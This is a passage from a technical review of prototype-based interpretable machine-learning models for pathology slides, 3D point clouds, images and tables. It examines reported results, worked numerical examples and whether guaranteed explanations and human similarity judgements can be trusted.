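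score = Σ aᵢ wₖ sᵢₖ,

where the sum runs over all patches i and prototypes k. Here aᵢ is the patch's attention weight, sᵢₖ is its similarity to the prototype, and wₖ is the prototype's weight for the class.

Suppose three patches have similarities of 6, 1 and 0 to a tumour prototype and attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The slide's similarity to the prototype is the attention-weighted sum, 4.4. If the prototype has a weight of 0.5 for "cancer", it adds 2.2 to the cancer score, and 2.1 of this comes from the first patch. A pathologist can compare that patch with the training example that the prototype represents.

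The prototypes determine the output here because the last layer receives only averaged similarities. The attention weights are less transparent because a small network computes them and the reader sees only the resulting weights. Rymarczyk and colleagues tested ProtoMIL on five collections of bags, including tissue slides, and its accuracy was close to that of models without prototypes.

PANTHER, which Song, Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, learns its prototypes without any labels. It treats the patch vectors of a slide as samples from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions,

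p(h) = Σ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ),

where component k has the share πₖ, the mean μₖ and the spread Σₖ. Clustering patches from many slides gives the starting means, which are the prototypes. For each slide, PANTHER then works out how strongly every patch belongs to every component and uses these memberships to re-estimate the shares, means and spreads.

For example, suppose four patches have one feature each, with values of 10, 8, 2 and 1. If their memberships in a component are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, its share is 2.0/4 = 0.5 and its mean is (9 + 6.4 + 0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 7.95. The share is easy to understand because it means that about half of the slide resembles this prototype. It also preserves the proportions that a subspace loses, so slides with 1% and 99% tumour get very different descriptions.

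PANTHER's slide description contains each prototype's mean and spread as well as its share of the patches. With 16 prototypes and patch vectors of 1,024 numbers, the description has 32,784 numbers, only 16 of which are shares. The prototypes organise these numbers, and a separate classifier takes them as input. If the classifier is linear, one can at least add up the contribution from each prototype, but if it is a multilayer network, the prototypes only help form a representation. Song and colleagues tested PANTHER on 13 datasets for cancer subtypes and survival, where it matched or outperformed models trained with slide labels.

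### Two slide models from 2026

HPDP, the model in *Hierarchical Prototype-based Domain Priors for Multiple Instance Learning in Multimodal Histopathology Analysis* (Qiu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), has two groups of prototypes. The four "prior experts" are based on the assumption that tissue falls into a few familiar types. A clustering algorithm finds the average patch of each of four clusters, and a training penalty keeps each prior expert close to one of these averages. The "adaptive experts" have no such penalty, so training can move them wherever they improve the prediction. For each prototype, the model then computes a weighted sum of the patches, giving more weight to patches that resemble it.

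Up to this point, the result can still be traced back to kinds of tissue, but the next steps complicate this. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, receives a scaled-down image of the slide and generates a description of it. A text encoder turns the description into a vector, which a network uses to rescale and shift the numbers gathered for each prototype. An attention layer then mixes the results, and a final network makes the prediction. Two slides with identical prototype matches could therefore get different predictions because GPT-4.1 generated different descriptions for them.

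Qiu and colleagues measured how much each component adds. The table shows the AUC in percent, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive slide above a random negative one, so chance is 50. The lung task is to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene, using slides from one medical centre. The CAMELYON-16 task is to find breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes.

| Components | Lung slides | CAMELYON-16 |
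|---|---|---|
| Images only | 69.00 | 78.36 |
| Images and text | 79.48 | 85.21 |
| Images, text and coordinates | 80.25 | 85.44 |
| The same, with prototypes | 82.80 | 87.92 |
| The same, with text alignment instead of prototypes | 82.43 | 88.90 |
| Full model | 83.64 | 89.05 |

Adding the text raises the AUC by 10.5 points on the lung slides, and adding the prototypes raises it by 2.6. On CAMELYON-16, text alignment without prototypes comes within 0.15 points of the full model. HPDP scored higher than every competing classifier on all four classification datasets, but most of those competitors received no text, so its accuracy is weak evidence that prototypes help. Qiu and colleagues' description of the decision process as transparent doesn't fit a model in which generated text contributes so much.

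The paper also argues that four prior experts work best because tumour tissue has four basic components. The differences are too small to support this, since results vary by about 1 to 2.5 points between runs. On CAMELYON-16, the AUC is 89.05 with four experts and 88.94 with three, and on the lung slides it is 83.64 with four and 83.15 with five.

PID-LRSC, the other 2026 model, uses prototypes to decide which parts of a slide deserve attention. Li and Huang (2026), in *Prototype Instance-semantic Disentanglement with Low-rank Regularized Subspace Clustering for WSIs Explainable Recognition*, begin with the problem that tumour often fills only a small part of a slide and can look very similar to precancerous tissue. Their model first sorts the patches of a slide into three clusters. It uses a learned distance,

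d(z₁, z₂) = ‖W(z₁ − z₂)‖,

where the matrix W reduces the patch vectors to fewer dimensions. A penalty encourages W to use as few of these dimensions as possible, which is meant to remove the repetitive variation among normal patches.

The model then compares each cluster with a stored group of prototype patches. It labels the nearest cluster "tumour", the farthest "background" and the remaining one "non-tumour". It weights each cluster's features by 1 minus the cluster's distance, so distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would give weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The printed formula gives the two farther clusters the same weight, although the accompanying text defines a separate middle distance. The weighted features and the prototype patches go to a pooling step and a classifier. The prototypes therefore influence how much each cluster counts, but an ordinary network still produces the classification.

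The labels also depend only on the ranking of the three distances. The model would label the nearest cluster "tumour" even on a slide with no tumour. A pathologist reading the coloured map needs the distances too, because a cluster at distance 0.8 can get the same colour as one at distance 0.1.

On one collection of cancer slides, PID-LRSC had an accuracy of 91.30% and an AUC of 0.9590, while the best competing model, ACMIL-MHA, reached 85.51% and 0.9219. But Li and Huang's own network reached 86.96% and 0.9567 without clustering or prototypes, so these two components explain little of the lead in AUC. Li and Huang credit end-to-end training, in which the whole network learns together. Clustering and prototypes improved accuracy more. The reported percentages fit a test set of 138 slides, in which case the full model classified 126 correctly and the plain version 120. A difference of six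 slides in one experiment is promising, but repeated runs would show how stable it is.

### Interpretable3D: the nearest object decides

A 3D scan is a set of points, each with three coordinates. Unlike a tissue patch, a single point shows nothing a reader could recognize, so *Interpretable3D* (Feng, Quan and colleagues, 2024) uses whole objects as prototypes.

Interpretable3D first uses an ordinary point network to turn the 1,024 points of an object into one vector. It then compares this vector with 15 prototypes for each class by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and gives the object the class of the most similar prototype. No layer of weights follows the comparison, so a single training object determines the answer.

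Feng and colleagues train the prototypes in two alternating steps. The first step uses optimal transport to divide the training objects of each class into 15 groups of roughly equal size, then moves each prototype towards the average of its group. Equal sizes prevent one prototype from representing most of a class while others go unused. The second step adjusts the prototypes with learning vector quantization, as in GRLGQ. One of the printed update rules pushes the correct prototype away and pulls the wrong one closer, but the text describes the usual rule, which does the opposite. During the last 20 rounds of training, each prototype takes the vector of the most similar training object, much like projection in ProtoPNet.

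The table shows the percentage of objects classified correctly with four point networks. ModelNet40 contains computer-made models of 40 kinds of objects, and ScanObjectNN contains scans of real objects, which are often noisy or partly hidden.

| Network | ModelNet40, ordinary classifier | ModelNet40, prototypes | ScanObjectNN, ordinary classifier | ScanObjectNN, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
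| PointNet2 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| DGCNN | 92.9 | 93.5 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| PointMLP | 94.1 | 94.1 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| PointNeXt | 94.0 | 94.3 | 87.7 | 88.0 |

Most of the gains are too small to show that prototypes improve accuracy. Feng and colleagues report a variation of 0.1 to 0.2 points across three runs for their best models on ScanObjectNN, and no variation for the ordinary classifiers. The results do show that choosing the nearest prototype barely reduces accuracy. With PointNeXt on ModelNet40, a version of ProtoPNet with 6,000 prototypes reached 92.8%, compared with 94.3% for Interpretable3D with 600.

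The explanations are most useful when the model is wrong. It classified one bottle as a flower pot, with a normalised similarity of 0.43 to a flower pot prototype and 0.39 to a bottle prototype. A user can see that the decision was close and that the two prototypes have similar shapes. However, the normalised values are relative, like the weights in LGDESetNet, so a user can't tell from them whether an object resembles none of the prototypes.

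Interpretable3D also doesn't show which parts of the two objects match. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users can't see how the network turns points into features. If the model calls a chair a sofa, the user learns which sofa the chair resembled, but not whether the armrests or the seat caused the error. PointNet's critical points would help, but only in networks that use max pooling.

### Prototypes for parts that a robot can use

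Affordance detection means finding the parts of an object that allow an action, such as gripping, sitting or cutting. A robot can use it to find which part of a mug to hold. In *Interpretable Affordance Detection on 3D Point Clouds with Probabilistic Prototypes*, Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025) match prototypes with single points instead of whole objects for this task.

A point network gives each of an object's 2,048 points a vector of 128 numbers. A prototype consists of an anchor vector, a mean similarity μ and a spread σ. The model calculates the cosine similarity s between a point's vector and the anchor, then uses the height of a Gaussian curve at s as the match score. The curve covers only values from −1 to 1, the possible range of a cosine.

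For example, with a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.1, a point with a similarity of 0.9 gets a match of 4.7, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.05. A point identical to the anchor gets only 2.9, because its similarity of 1 is past the peak. The points nearest to the anchor aren't always the best matches, so an explanation should display the best matches instead. The learned spread lets some prototypes respond to a narrow range of points and others to a broad one.

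The final classifier receives only the matches, so the prototypes determine which action the model assigns to each point. To explain a result, the model highlights the points that match a prototype on the new object and on similar training objects. For the action "contain", the highlighted region wraps around the hollow part of an object.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and annotated regions divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over all actions. Prototypes raised this score from 18.6% to 21.5% with the PointNet++ network and from 16.4% to 18.4% with DGCNN, but lowered it from 14.1% to 12.8% with PointTransformerV3. All of these scores are low. For the action "pull", the score was about 0.1% with or without prototypes, so explaining those predictions is of little use.

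The improvement also depends on how many prototypes each action has. Three gave the score of 21.5%, while five gave 18.0% and ten gave 17.3%, both below the network without prototypes. Li and colleagues compared these prototype counts on the same validation data they used for the main result, because the benchmark's test data aren't public. This may have slightly favoured the prototype model.

Each prototype matches single points, but each point's vector contains information about the whole object. The prototype for "sittable" responds to flat surfaces on chairs but not to table tops. This helps the robot, but it makes the highlighted points harder to interpret. A reader who sees a highlighted seat might think that flatness alone caused the match, but the chair's back and legs also influenced the vectors of the seat's points.

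A prototype for "cut" gives the right prediction but responds mainly to a single point instead of the whole edge of the blade. This would not have been visible in an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may encode thin objects poorly or that training hasn't fully optimised the prototype.

### Do unordered patches discard evidence?

A model can treat a point cloud as an unordered set without losing the points' positions, because a point's coordinates are its content and shuffling the list doesn't change them. Treating tissue patches as an unordered set might lose important evidence about their positions.

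Tissue slides differ from point clouds because a patch's vector describes its appearance, while a separate table holds its coordinates. Gleason grading of prostate cancer depends on how well the tumour forms glands. Lobular breast cancer tends to grow in single-file strands, unlike ductal cancer. A 256-pixel patch can show some of this structure, but it can't show how tissue is arranged across the slide.

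Adding coordinates to the patch vectors doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. Suppose two patches have values 3 and 7, and their positions have codes 1 and 2. Adding each code to its patch and summing the results gives (3 + 1) + (7 + 2) = 13. If the patches swap positions, the sum is (3 + 2) + (7 + 1) = 13 again. A nonlinear step before the sum could give the two slides different sums, but the model has to learn to use it. HPDP adds position codes to its patch vectors. When Qiu and colleagues tested the codes without the prototypes, the codes raised the AUC on the lung slides by only 0.7 points.

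Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, call a model spatially blind if destroying the arrangement of the tissue hardly affects it on a task where arrangement matters. Their test keeps every patch vector but randomly reassigns the coordinates, so the slide contains the same tissue with different patches as neighbours. On breast cancer slides, several established models had nearly the same AUC after shuffling, which Li and Su took as evidence that the models ignore tissue structure.

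Some of that evidence is uninformative. In *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis*, a later and more careful version of the study, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a model without coordinates must give the same output after shuffling, because its input hasn't changed. TransMIL, a transformer for slides, does have a position module, but it arranges patches by their place in the list instead of their physical coordinates, so its stable output doesn't show that it failed to learn from positions. The two studies share authors and main results, so the second corrects the first but doesn't independently confirm it.

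The results are more informative for models whose inputs change with shuffling. PatchGCN connects neighbouring patches in a graph, and 2DMambaMIL processes the slide as a two-dimensional layout. Li and colleagues rebuilt these inputs after shuffling and ran the trained models again. Across four datasets, the AUC fell by 0.007 to 0.022 for PatchGCN and by 0.003 to 0.008 for 2DMambaMIL. These models use the arrangement of patches, but they keep most of their performance without it. Li and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between runs, so the smallest drops may be noise.

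An artificial task tests arrangement separately from appearance. Each set contains 50 handwritten digits with assigned positions, including one each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In positive sets, these five odd digits lie close together, and in negative sets all the digits are scattered. Attention pooling receives no positions, and both classes contain the same mix of digits, so it could only perform at chance (AUC 0.505). The more interesting comparison is between two ways of training a model that does receive positions.

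### A prototype count with a spatial correction

That model, ResTopoMIL, starts with a prototype histogram. It distributes each patch over 32 prototypes according to distance, so a patch halfway between two prototypes counts half towards each. It then averages these amounts over the slide, and a small network predicts the label from the 32 proportions. A second part connects each patch with its eight nearest neighbours and passes information between them. The final score is the sum of the scores from both parts.

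On the digit task, the AUC was 0.684 when both parts trained together and 0.987 when the histogram part trained first and then stayed fixed. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of each training step, which depends on the remaining error. If a count of tissue types quickly removes most of the error, the spatial part gets little signal to learn from. However, the digit counts contain no information about the label, so a useful shortcut can't explain the digit result. Li and Su suggest that the joint model fits random variation in the counts instead.

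On real slides, the histogram alone performs surprisingly well.

| AUC | Prostate cancer grading | Breast cancer subtype |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype histogram only | 0.9027 | 0.9486 |
| Histogram with an added attention model, no positions | 0.9289 | 0.9752 |
| Full ResTopoMIL | 0.9426 | 0.9838 |
| Full ResTopoMIL after shuffling | 0.9052 | 0.9509 |

The histogram keeps 91% of the full model's AUC above the chance level of 0.5 for prostate cancer, and 93% for breast cancer. The gap looks larger in accuracy, which for prostate grading is 67.6% with the histogram and 75.5% with the full model.

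Adding an attention model without coordinates closes 66% of the remaining AUC gap for prostate cancer and 76% for breast cancer, so the 32 proportions evidently leave out useful details of how patches look. At most about a third of the improvement in these two tests depends on how the tissue is arranged, and some of that could come from other differences between the two additions.

The large drop after shuffling is consistent with this, because ResTopoMIL is trained to be sensitive to arrangement. Training penalises the model whenever its spatial part gives a slide and its shuffled copy similar vectors. The drop of 0.037 on the prostate slides therefore shows how strongly this model relies on neighbours. A different model might still get nearly the same accuracy from appearance.

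Some results suggest that the sensitivity is to real tissue structure. Rotating or mirroring the coordinates leaves the AUC unchanged, because every patch keeps its neighbours. On CAMELYON-16, scrambling the connections at the border between tumour and normal tissue lowered the AUC from 0.973 to 0.921, while scrambling those inside normal tissue lowered it only to 0.950.

ResTopoMIL had the best average result on eight of nine slide datasets, but only four of the improvements were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. For one of the four, stomach cancer survival, the printed confidence interval includes zero despite a very small p-value, probably because of a stray minus sign. So positions carry some evidence that unordered models discard, but discarding it reduces performance only modestly on these datasets.

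Recovering that evidence makes the explanation worse. The histogram part uses only prototypes, and a reader can list its 32 proportions. But the spatial part is a network that takes the original patch vectors as input, and its correction can reverse the histogram's prediction. Showing the two scores side by side would at least reveal when this happens.

### Combinations of elements

Prototypes for patches or points show which parts of the input contribute to a prediction, but the reader also needs to know how the model combines them. In the affordance model, for example, one prototype for "layable", the label for surfaces to lie on, responds most strongly to a single table leg. Li and colleagues explain that the leg alone wouldn't be enough to recognise the action, and that the prototype works only together with others. A picture with one leg highlighted doesn't show which other prototypes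 the model combines with this one.

Like single-skill prototypes, ProtoMIL's linear layer can't give a bonus when two kinds of tissue occur together. ResTopoMIL's histogram part can, because it passes the proportions through a network, but the bonus is then encoded in the network's weights and can't be seen in a list of proportions.

Proportions also can't describe how tissue types are arranged. Suppose two slides have the same histogram, with 40% tumour and 20% immune cells. In one slide the immune cells have moved into the tumour, and in the other they form a separate band. A pathologist might judge the two slides very differently.

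Combinations of tissue types are easier to explain than combinations of patches because there are fewer of them. A slide with 10,000 patches has about 50 million pairs of patches, but 32 tissue prototypes form only 496 pairs. A model could count how often each pair of types occurs side by side and give each count its own weight. Readers could then see, for example, that "tumour next to immune cells" raised the score, and look at examples from the slide. None of the slide models described here offers this kind of explanation.

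## Can prototype explanations be trusted?

Prototype models usually show only the few prototypes that match best, which can mislead readers in two ways. The matches shown may not be enough to determine the prediction, and a match with a high score may not look like a match to a person. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from work on photographs.

### The best match may not settle the prediction

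*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first problem with an invented model that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. The model works like ProtoPNet and has five prototypes.

| Prototype | Highest similarity in the photograph | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
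| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The weighted similarities add up to 47 points for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". If the explanation shows only the best match, the reader learns that the photograph contains a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. But another photograph could have the same score for that beak, along with a 6 for the emperor's beak and a 7 for its neck patch. The model would then predict "emperor", by 137 points to 115, even though the explanation would be the same.

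An abductive latent explanation rules this out. It is a set of statements about the similarities between an input and the prototypes, chosen so that

every input x for which the statements are true gets class c,

where c is the class that the model predicted for the original input. This is a sufficient reason in the sense of Barceló and colleagues, except that it fixes similarity scores instead of input features. For a photograph, the reader gets a list of matched parts instead of a list of pixels.

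The easiest way to find such an explanation is to list the scores from the highest down. If the list stops at 8, every unlisted score lies between 0 and 8. To test the list, we give each unlisted prototype the value in this range that helps the other class most. In the example, the emperor's beak, the neck patch and the black back get 8, and the royal crests get 0. "Emperor" would then get 216 points and "royal" 120, so the score of 8 alone doesn't guarantee the prediction.

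Once we add the next score, the 3 for the emperor's neck patch, the remaining scores can't exceed 3. The worst case is now 81 points for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", so these two scores guarantee the prediction. The second score is evidence for the wrong class, so an explanation that showed only the matches in favour of "royal" would omit it, even though the guarantee depends on it.

### Tighter limits from distances

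Soria and colleagues also use the distances between prototypes to bound the similarity scores that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B. By the triangle inequality, the patch is between 4 and 6 away from B, so ProtoPNet's formula gives it a similarity to B of at most 0.06. That similarity doesn't have to be listed in the explanation.

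A second distance can narrow the limits further. If a patch is at distance 5 from each of two prototypes that are 6 apart, it must lie on a sphere of radius 4 around the point halfway between them. Suppose a third prototype is 10 away from this halfway point, at right angles to the line between the first two. By the triangle inequality alone, the patch is between 5.4 and 15.4 away from the third prototype. Because the patch lies on the sphere, this range narrows to between 6 and 14.

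A prototype's score is its highest similarity to any patch, so the limits have to cover every patch. This kind of explanation needs at least one distance per patch, or 49 for a 7 × 7 grid. Soria and colleagues' program adds patch-prototype pairs until they guarantee the prediction. It then tries removing each pair in turn and keeps only those needed for the guarantee.

### How long are guaranteed explanations?

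Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet model on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many of the highest scores it took, on average, to guarantee a prediction.

| Collection | Prototypes | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
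| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The average is above ten for every collection except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which show a fixed number of top prototypes, are misleading for these models. Averages can't establish "nearly all", because many correct predictions for cars may have needed fewer than ten scores even though the average was 12.3. But for birds and flowers, the averages are so high that a list of ten is probably too short for most photographs.

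The guarantee is also very strict, because it covers combinations of scores that might not occur in any real photograph. Using distances excludes some of these combinations. On CIFAR-10, where the network reduces each image to a single vector, the triangle inequality shortened the average explanation from 41.4 scores to 8.7. It didn't help with the birds, where correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average and wrong ones needed all 98,000. A more forgiving test would be to find real photographs with nearly the same top scores and count how many get a different prediction.

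Soria and colleagues suggest using an explanation's length as a warning that the model is uncertain, since wrong predictions need longer explanations. But a prediction with a narrow lead over the next class generally takes more scores to guarantee, so the size of the lead might be just as good a warning, and it takes almost no work to compute.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) helps explain why the lists get so long. It compares ProtoPNet with two later models, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, which both let classes share prototypes. It counts a prototype as active for a bird photograph if their similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity between that photograph and any prototype. On average, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active per photograph, compared with 168 of 205 for ProtoPool and 68 of 858 for PIP-Net.

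However, most active prototypes don't affect the points for a given species. In the ProtoPNet models, 99.3% of the weights between prototypes and species were zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per species. Around 14 scores would be enough to calculate the points for the predicted species exactly. Guaranteeing the prediction takes many more scores because it also requires ruling out the other 199 species.

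The same evaluation measures prototype quality using the five most active prototypes in each image, since users normally see only a few. *ProtoMask* (2025), which presents another prototype model for images, also describes five as a reasonable number to show. People may not want to read more than five, but tests limited to those five can't detect problems in the other prototypes that influence the prediction.

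Removing some of the other prototypes has had little measurable effect on accuracy. ProtoPNet has an optional pruning step that deletes prototypes that seem to represent the background. After pruning, accuracy on the birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* takes this as a sign that the deleted prototypes were important. But accuracy varied by more than one percentage point between runs, and on another collection of animal photographs it rose slightly after pruning, from 90.0% to 90.2%.

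### Shorter lists in newer models

ProtoPNet may be an unfavourable case. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to models that measure similarity in other ways. For models such as TesNet, which use cosine similarity, it applies the triangle inequality to the angles between vectors. If a patch is 20 degrees from one prototype, and that prototype is 70 degrees from a second, the patch must be between 50 and 90 degrees from the second, so their cosine similarity is between 0 and 0.64.

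The argument is simpler for PIP-Net because each patch's similarities to all prototypes add up to 1. If a patch has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype, its similarity to any other can't exceed 0.1. For models with Gaussian prototypes, Soria and colleagues convert each similarity back into a distance and use spheres as before. For ProtoPool, which subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest one, they calculate limits for both numbers and combine them.

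The next table shows the results for birds when the scores are listed from highest to lowest. The spread is the standard deviation across photographs.

| Model | Accuracy in % | Average number of scores | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 | 218 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 | 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 | 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 | 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 | 38 |

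PIP-Net needs far fewer scores than ProtoPNet at about the same accuracy. The spread in its number of scores per photograph is twice the average, so a few photographs need very long lists and most need fewer than 18 scores. For many photographs, PIP-Net's guaranteed explanation may therefore be short enough to read.

It is less clear how much of this comes from PIP-Net's design. PIP-Net did less well on flowers, where its shortest explanations averaged 103 scores. Soria and colleagues report that PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on all three collections they tested, but this may not hold for the pets. TesNet needed 4.4% of its prototypes on the pets, which would be about 16 if it had the usual ten per breed, compared with 30 for PIP-Net. Soria and colleagues also warn that the number of prototypes and the size of the patch grid affect these comparisons.

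The distance methods take much longer to run. For a ProtoPNet prediction about a bird, listing scores by rank took about one second, while the method with spheres took 41 minutes on average. For TesNet and the Gaussian model, the distance methods didn't finish on this collection within the time limit.

### Short lists and set cover

Finding the shortest list is again a search over subsets. Choosing a few prototypes from a large stock of real examples, before a model makes any predictions, involves a similar search. Bien and Tibshirani treated this choice as a set-cover problem. Each candidate covers the training examples within a chosen distance of it, and the goal is to cover all the examples with as few candidates as possible.

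Suppose there are six job postings. Candidate A covers postings 1, 2, 3 and 4, B covers 1, 2 and 5, and C covers 3, 4 and 6. A greedy method picks A first because A covers the most postings, then needs B for posting 5 and C for posting 6. But B and C alone cover all six.

Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard in general. The greedy method is fast, and for 1,000 examples it never uses more than about 7.5 times as many prototypes as necessary. Exact solvers are another option, and according to Vidal and Ferry, they can often prove that their answer is close to the best one when they can't find the best one. Models like ProtoPNet avoid the search because the designer fixes the number of prototypes and training adjusts the prototypes themselves. Elhadri and colleagues describe how to find the best number as an open problem. Fewer prototypes are easier to read, but more of them let the model represent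 finer distinctions.

Sets can contain too many candidate prototypes to compare easily. A collection of 1,000 photographs offers 1,000 whole images as candidates, but 1,000 job postings with ten skills each contain up to about a million subsets. LGDESetNet keeps the number manageable by considering only subsets that it selects from frequent combinations of skills.

Finding the smallest guaranteed explanation can also be a set-cover problem. Suppose that unlisted scores can take any value between 0 and 1, as in PIP-Net, and that each listed score is enough to rule out certain rival classes. If the six postings in the example are rival classes and A, B and C are scores, the smallest guaranteed explanation is the smallest cover, B and C. With only two classes, there is one rival to rule out, so one can add the scores that most reduce the rival's best possible result until it can't win.

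Soria and colleagues' programs avoid the full search by accepting lists that may not be the shortest possible. Listing prototypes by rank leaves at most 2,000 lists to check for 2,000 prototypes, but the list must include every high score, even one that hardly affects the decision. The distance methods stop once they can't remove any more pairs. Each check is quick because the last layer only adds up weighted scores, so the worst case for each rival can be calculated directly from the limits on those scores.

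### Do people see the same similarity?

A guaranteed explanation is useful only if readers understand what the similarities mean. Kim and colleagues (2021) say their study, *HIVE*, was the first to test this with people for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree is a decision tree in which each step checks whether a photograph contains a certain prototype. Participants rated how similar the matched parts looked, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's scores.

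For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In one example that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that may look quite different to a person. Someone who takes a score of 0.99 to mean that two things look alike would be misled.

The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker. In two versions of the study, the rank correlations were −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12), neither of which was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues looked for a negative correlation, apparently because the best match has rank 1, so a negative value would mean that people and the model agree. The p-values are what one would get with about ten data points, so the correlation of −0.52 could reflect moderate agreement that the study was too small to confirm.

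Defenders of prototype models also object to the study's design. Davoodi and colleagues argue in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) that people's ratings on fine scales are unreliable when the concept being rated is vague. They also point out that *HIVE* sorts the prototypes by class and hides their similarity scores, whereas the models combine all prototypes and use the scores to make predictions.

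The first objection is serious, because noisy ratings push a correlation towards zero. It would help to know how well the participants agreed with one another. If their ratings hardly correlated among themselves, they couldn't correlate strongly with the model's scores either. Hiding the scores is easier to defend. Participants who had seen "0.99" next to a match would probably have rated it as more similar, and the study would no longer have measured their own judgement.

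A more basic reason for the gap, according to Elhadri and colleagues, is that a score doesn't show which property produced the match. A bird's wing could get the same score for resembling a prototype in colour, shape or texture. They also report that retraining the same model can produce different prototypes. A user who has learned to interpret one version may have to start again after an update.

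*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* finds that ProtoPNet's prototypes tend to respond to similar information, mostly general shape and colour, while PIP-Net's respond to clearly separate parts of the image. PIP-Net is also the most stable under small changes to an image, such as in brightness, largely because it is trained to match two altered versions of the same image to the same prototype. None of these measurements shows that people understand the prototypes better.

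### Proposed repairs

Several methods are designed to clarify what a match means. ProtoConcepts illustrates each prototype with several image patches instead of one, so the reader can look for what they have in common. If the patches show red wings of different shapes, colour is probably the reason for the match, but the reader still has to guess. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so the reader can see the role of colour directly, but it does not separate shape from texture.

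Another option is to change one property of the input and run the model again. If a wing still matches the prototype after its colour is changed, the match doesn't depend on colour. Elhadri and colleagues prefer this to asking a vision-language model to describe the prototype, because the description reflects what the vision-language model recognises, which may have little connection to what the original model uses.

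People can also correct the prototypes. In ProtoPDebug, users mark misleading prototypes, and further training discourages the model from learning them again. In one skin-cancer example, a PIP-Net prototype responded to coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions, which showed that the model had learned a shortcut. This is one of the best arguments for prototypes, since the prototype was useful even though it didn't guarantee any prediction. But Elhadri and colleagues warn that user feedback can lower accuracy if the model relies on valid features that people find unintuitive.

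### Prototypes for tabular data

Tables resemble sets of skills more than photographs do, because their columns have no natural order. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) argues that prototypes would help people who find long lists of feature scores hard to use. It proposes prototypes that specify ranges of values for a few columns. For example, the prototype of a luxury property could be an area of at least 250 m², a distance of at most 2 km from the centre and a construction date of 2020 or later.

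Karolczak and Stefanowski's main argument is psychological. People often judge things by comparing them with typical examples, and they can hold only a few items in mind at once. A prototype could therefore serve as a quick first check. If it looks wrong to a loan officer, they should look closer with other methods. Karolczak and Stefanowski also cite studies in which feature scores, the usual alternative, made people more likely to accept a model's mistakes.

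These are reasons to expect a benefit, but the paper has no experiments. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves describe the cognitive benefits as "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings". The *HIVE* results also raise a difficulty for the argument that an odd-looking prototype will prompt users to look more closely. If people and models judge similarity differently, a user may question a correct prediction because the prototype looks wrong, or accept a wrong one because it looks familiar.

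Karolczak and Stefanowski say that no existing method for tables can discover such combinations automatically in a way that generalises across domains. LGDESetNet comes fairly close for one type of table, because its prototypes are combinations of yes-or-no columns, one for each skill. But it doesn't have to find ranges for continuous values, which is a large part of the problem Karolczak and Stefanowski describe.

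They also propose artificial tables in which the correct combinations are known in advance. The same test would work for sets. For example, one could generate job postings whose salaries depend on a few chosen combinations of skills, train a model, and check whether its prototypes recover those combinations. A prototype taken from a real patient's record could reveal private information, a risk that artificial data avoids.

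### What carries over to sets?

Soria and colleagues tested their guarantees only on images, but the method of listing scores by rank doesn't depend on a grid. It should work for ProtoMIL, whose last layer is also a weighted sum. The list can't be longer than the number of prototypes, even for a slide with 10,000 patches. With two classes and a few dozen prototypes, it might be short enough to read. The distance methods are a poor fit because they need at least one distance per patch. Models that pass their matches through further networks, such as HPDP, would need a different way to calculate the worst case.

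LGDESetNet predicts a salary instead of a class, so a guarantee would have to be a range. In the earlier example, the one good match among 64 prototypes got only about 15% of the weight, so showing it alone would barely narrow the range. For this model, a short explanation would need to show the combined weight of the prototypes it leaves out.

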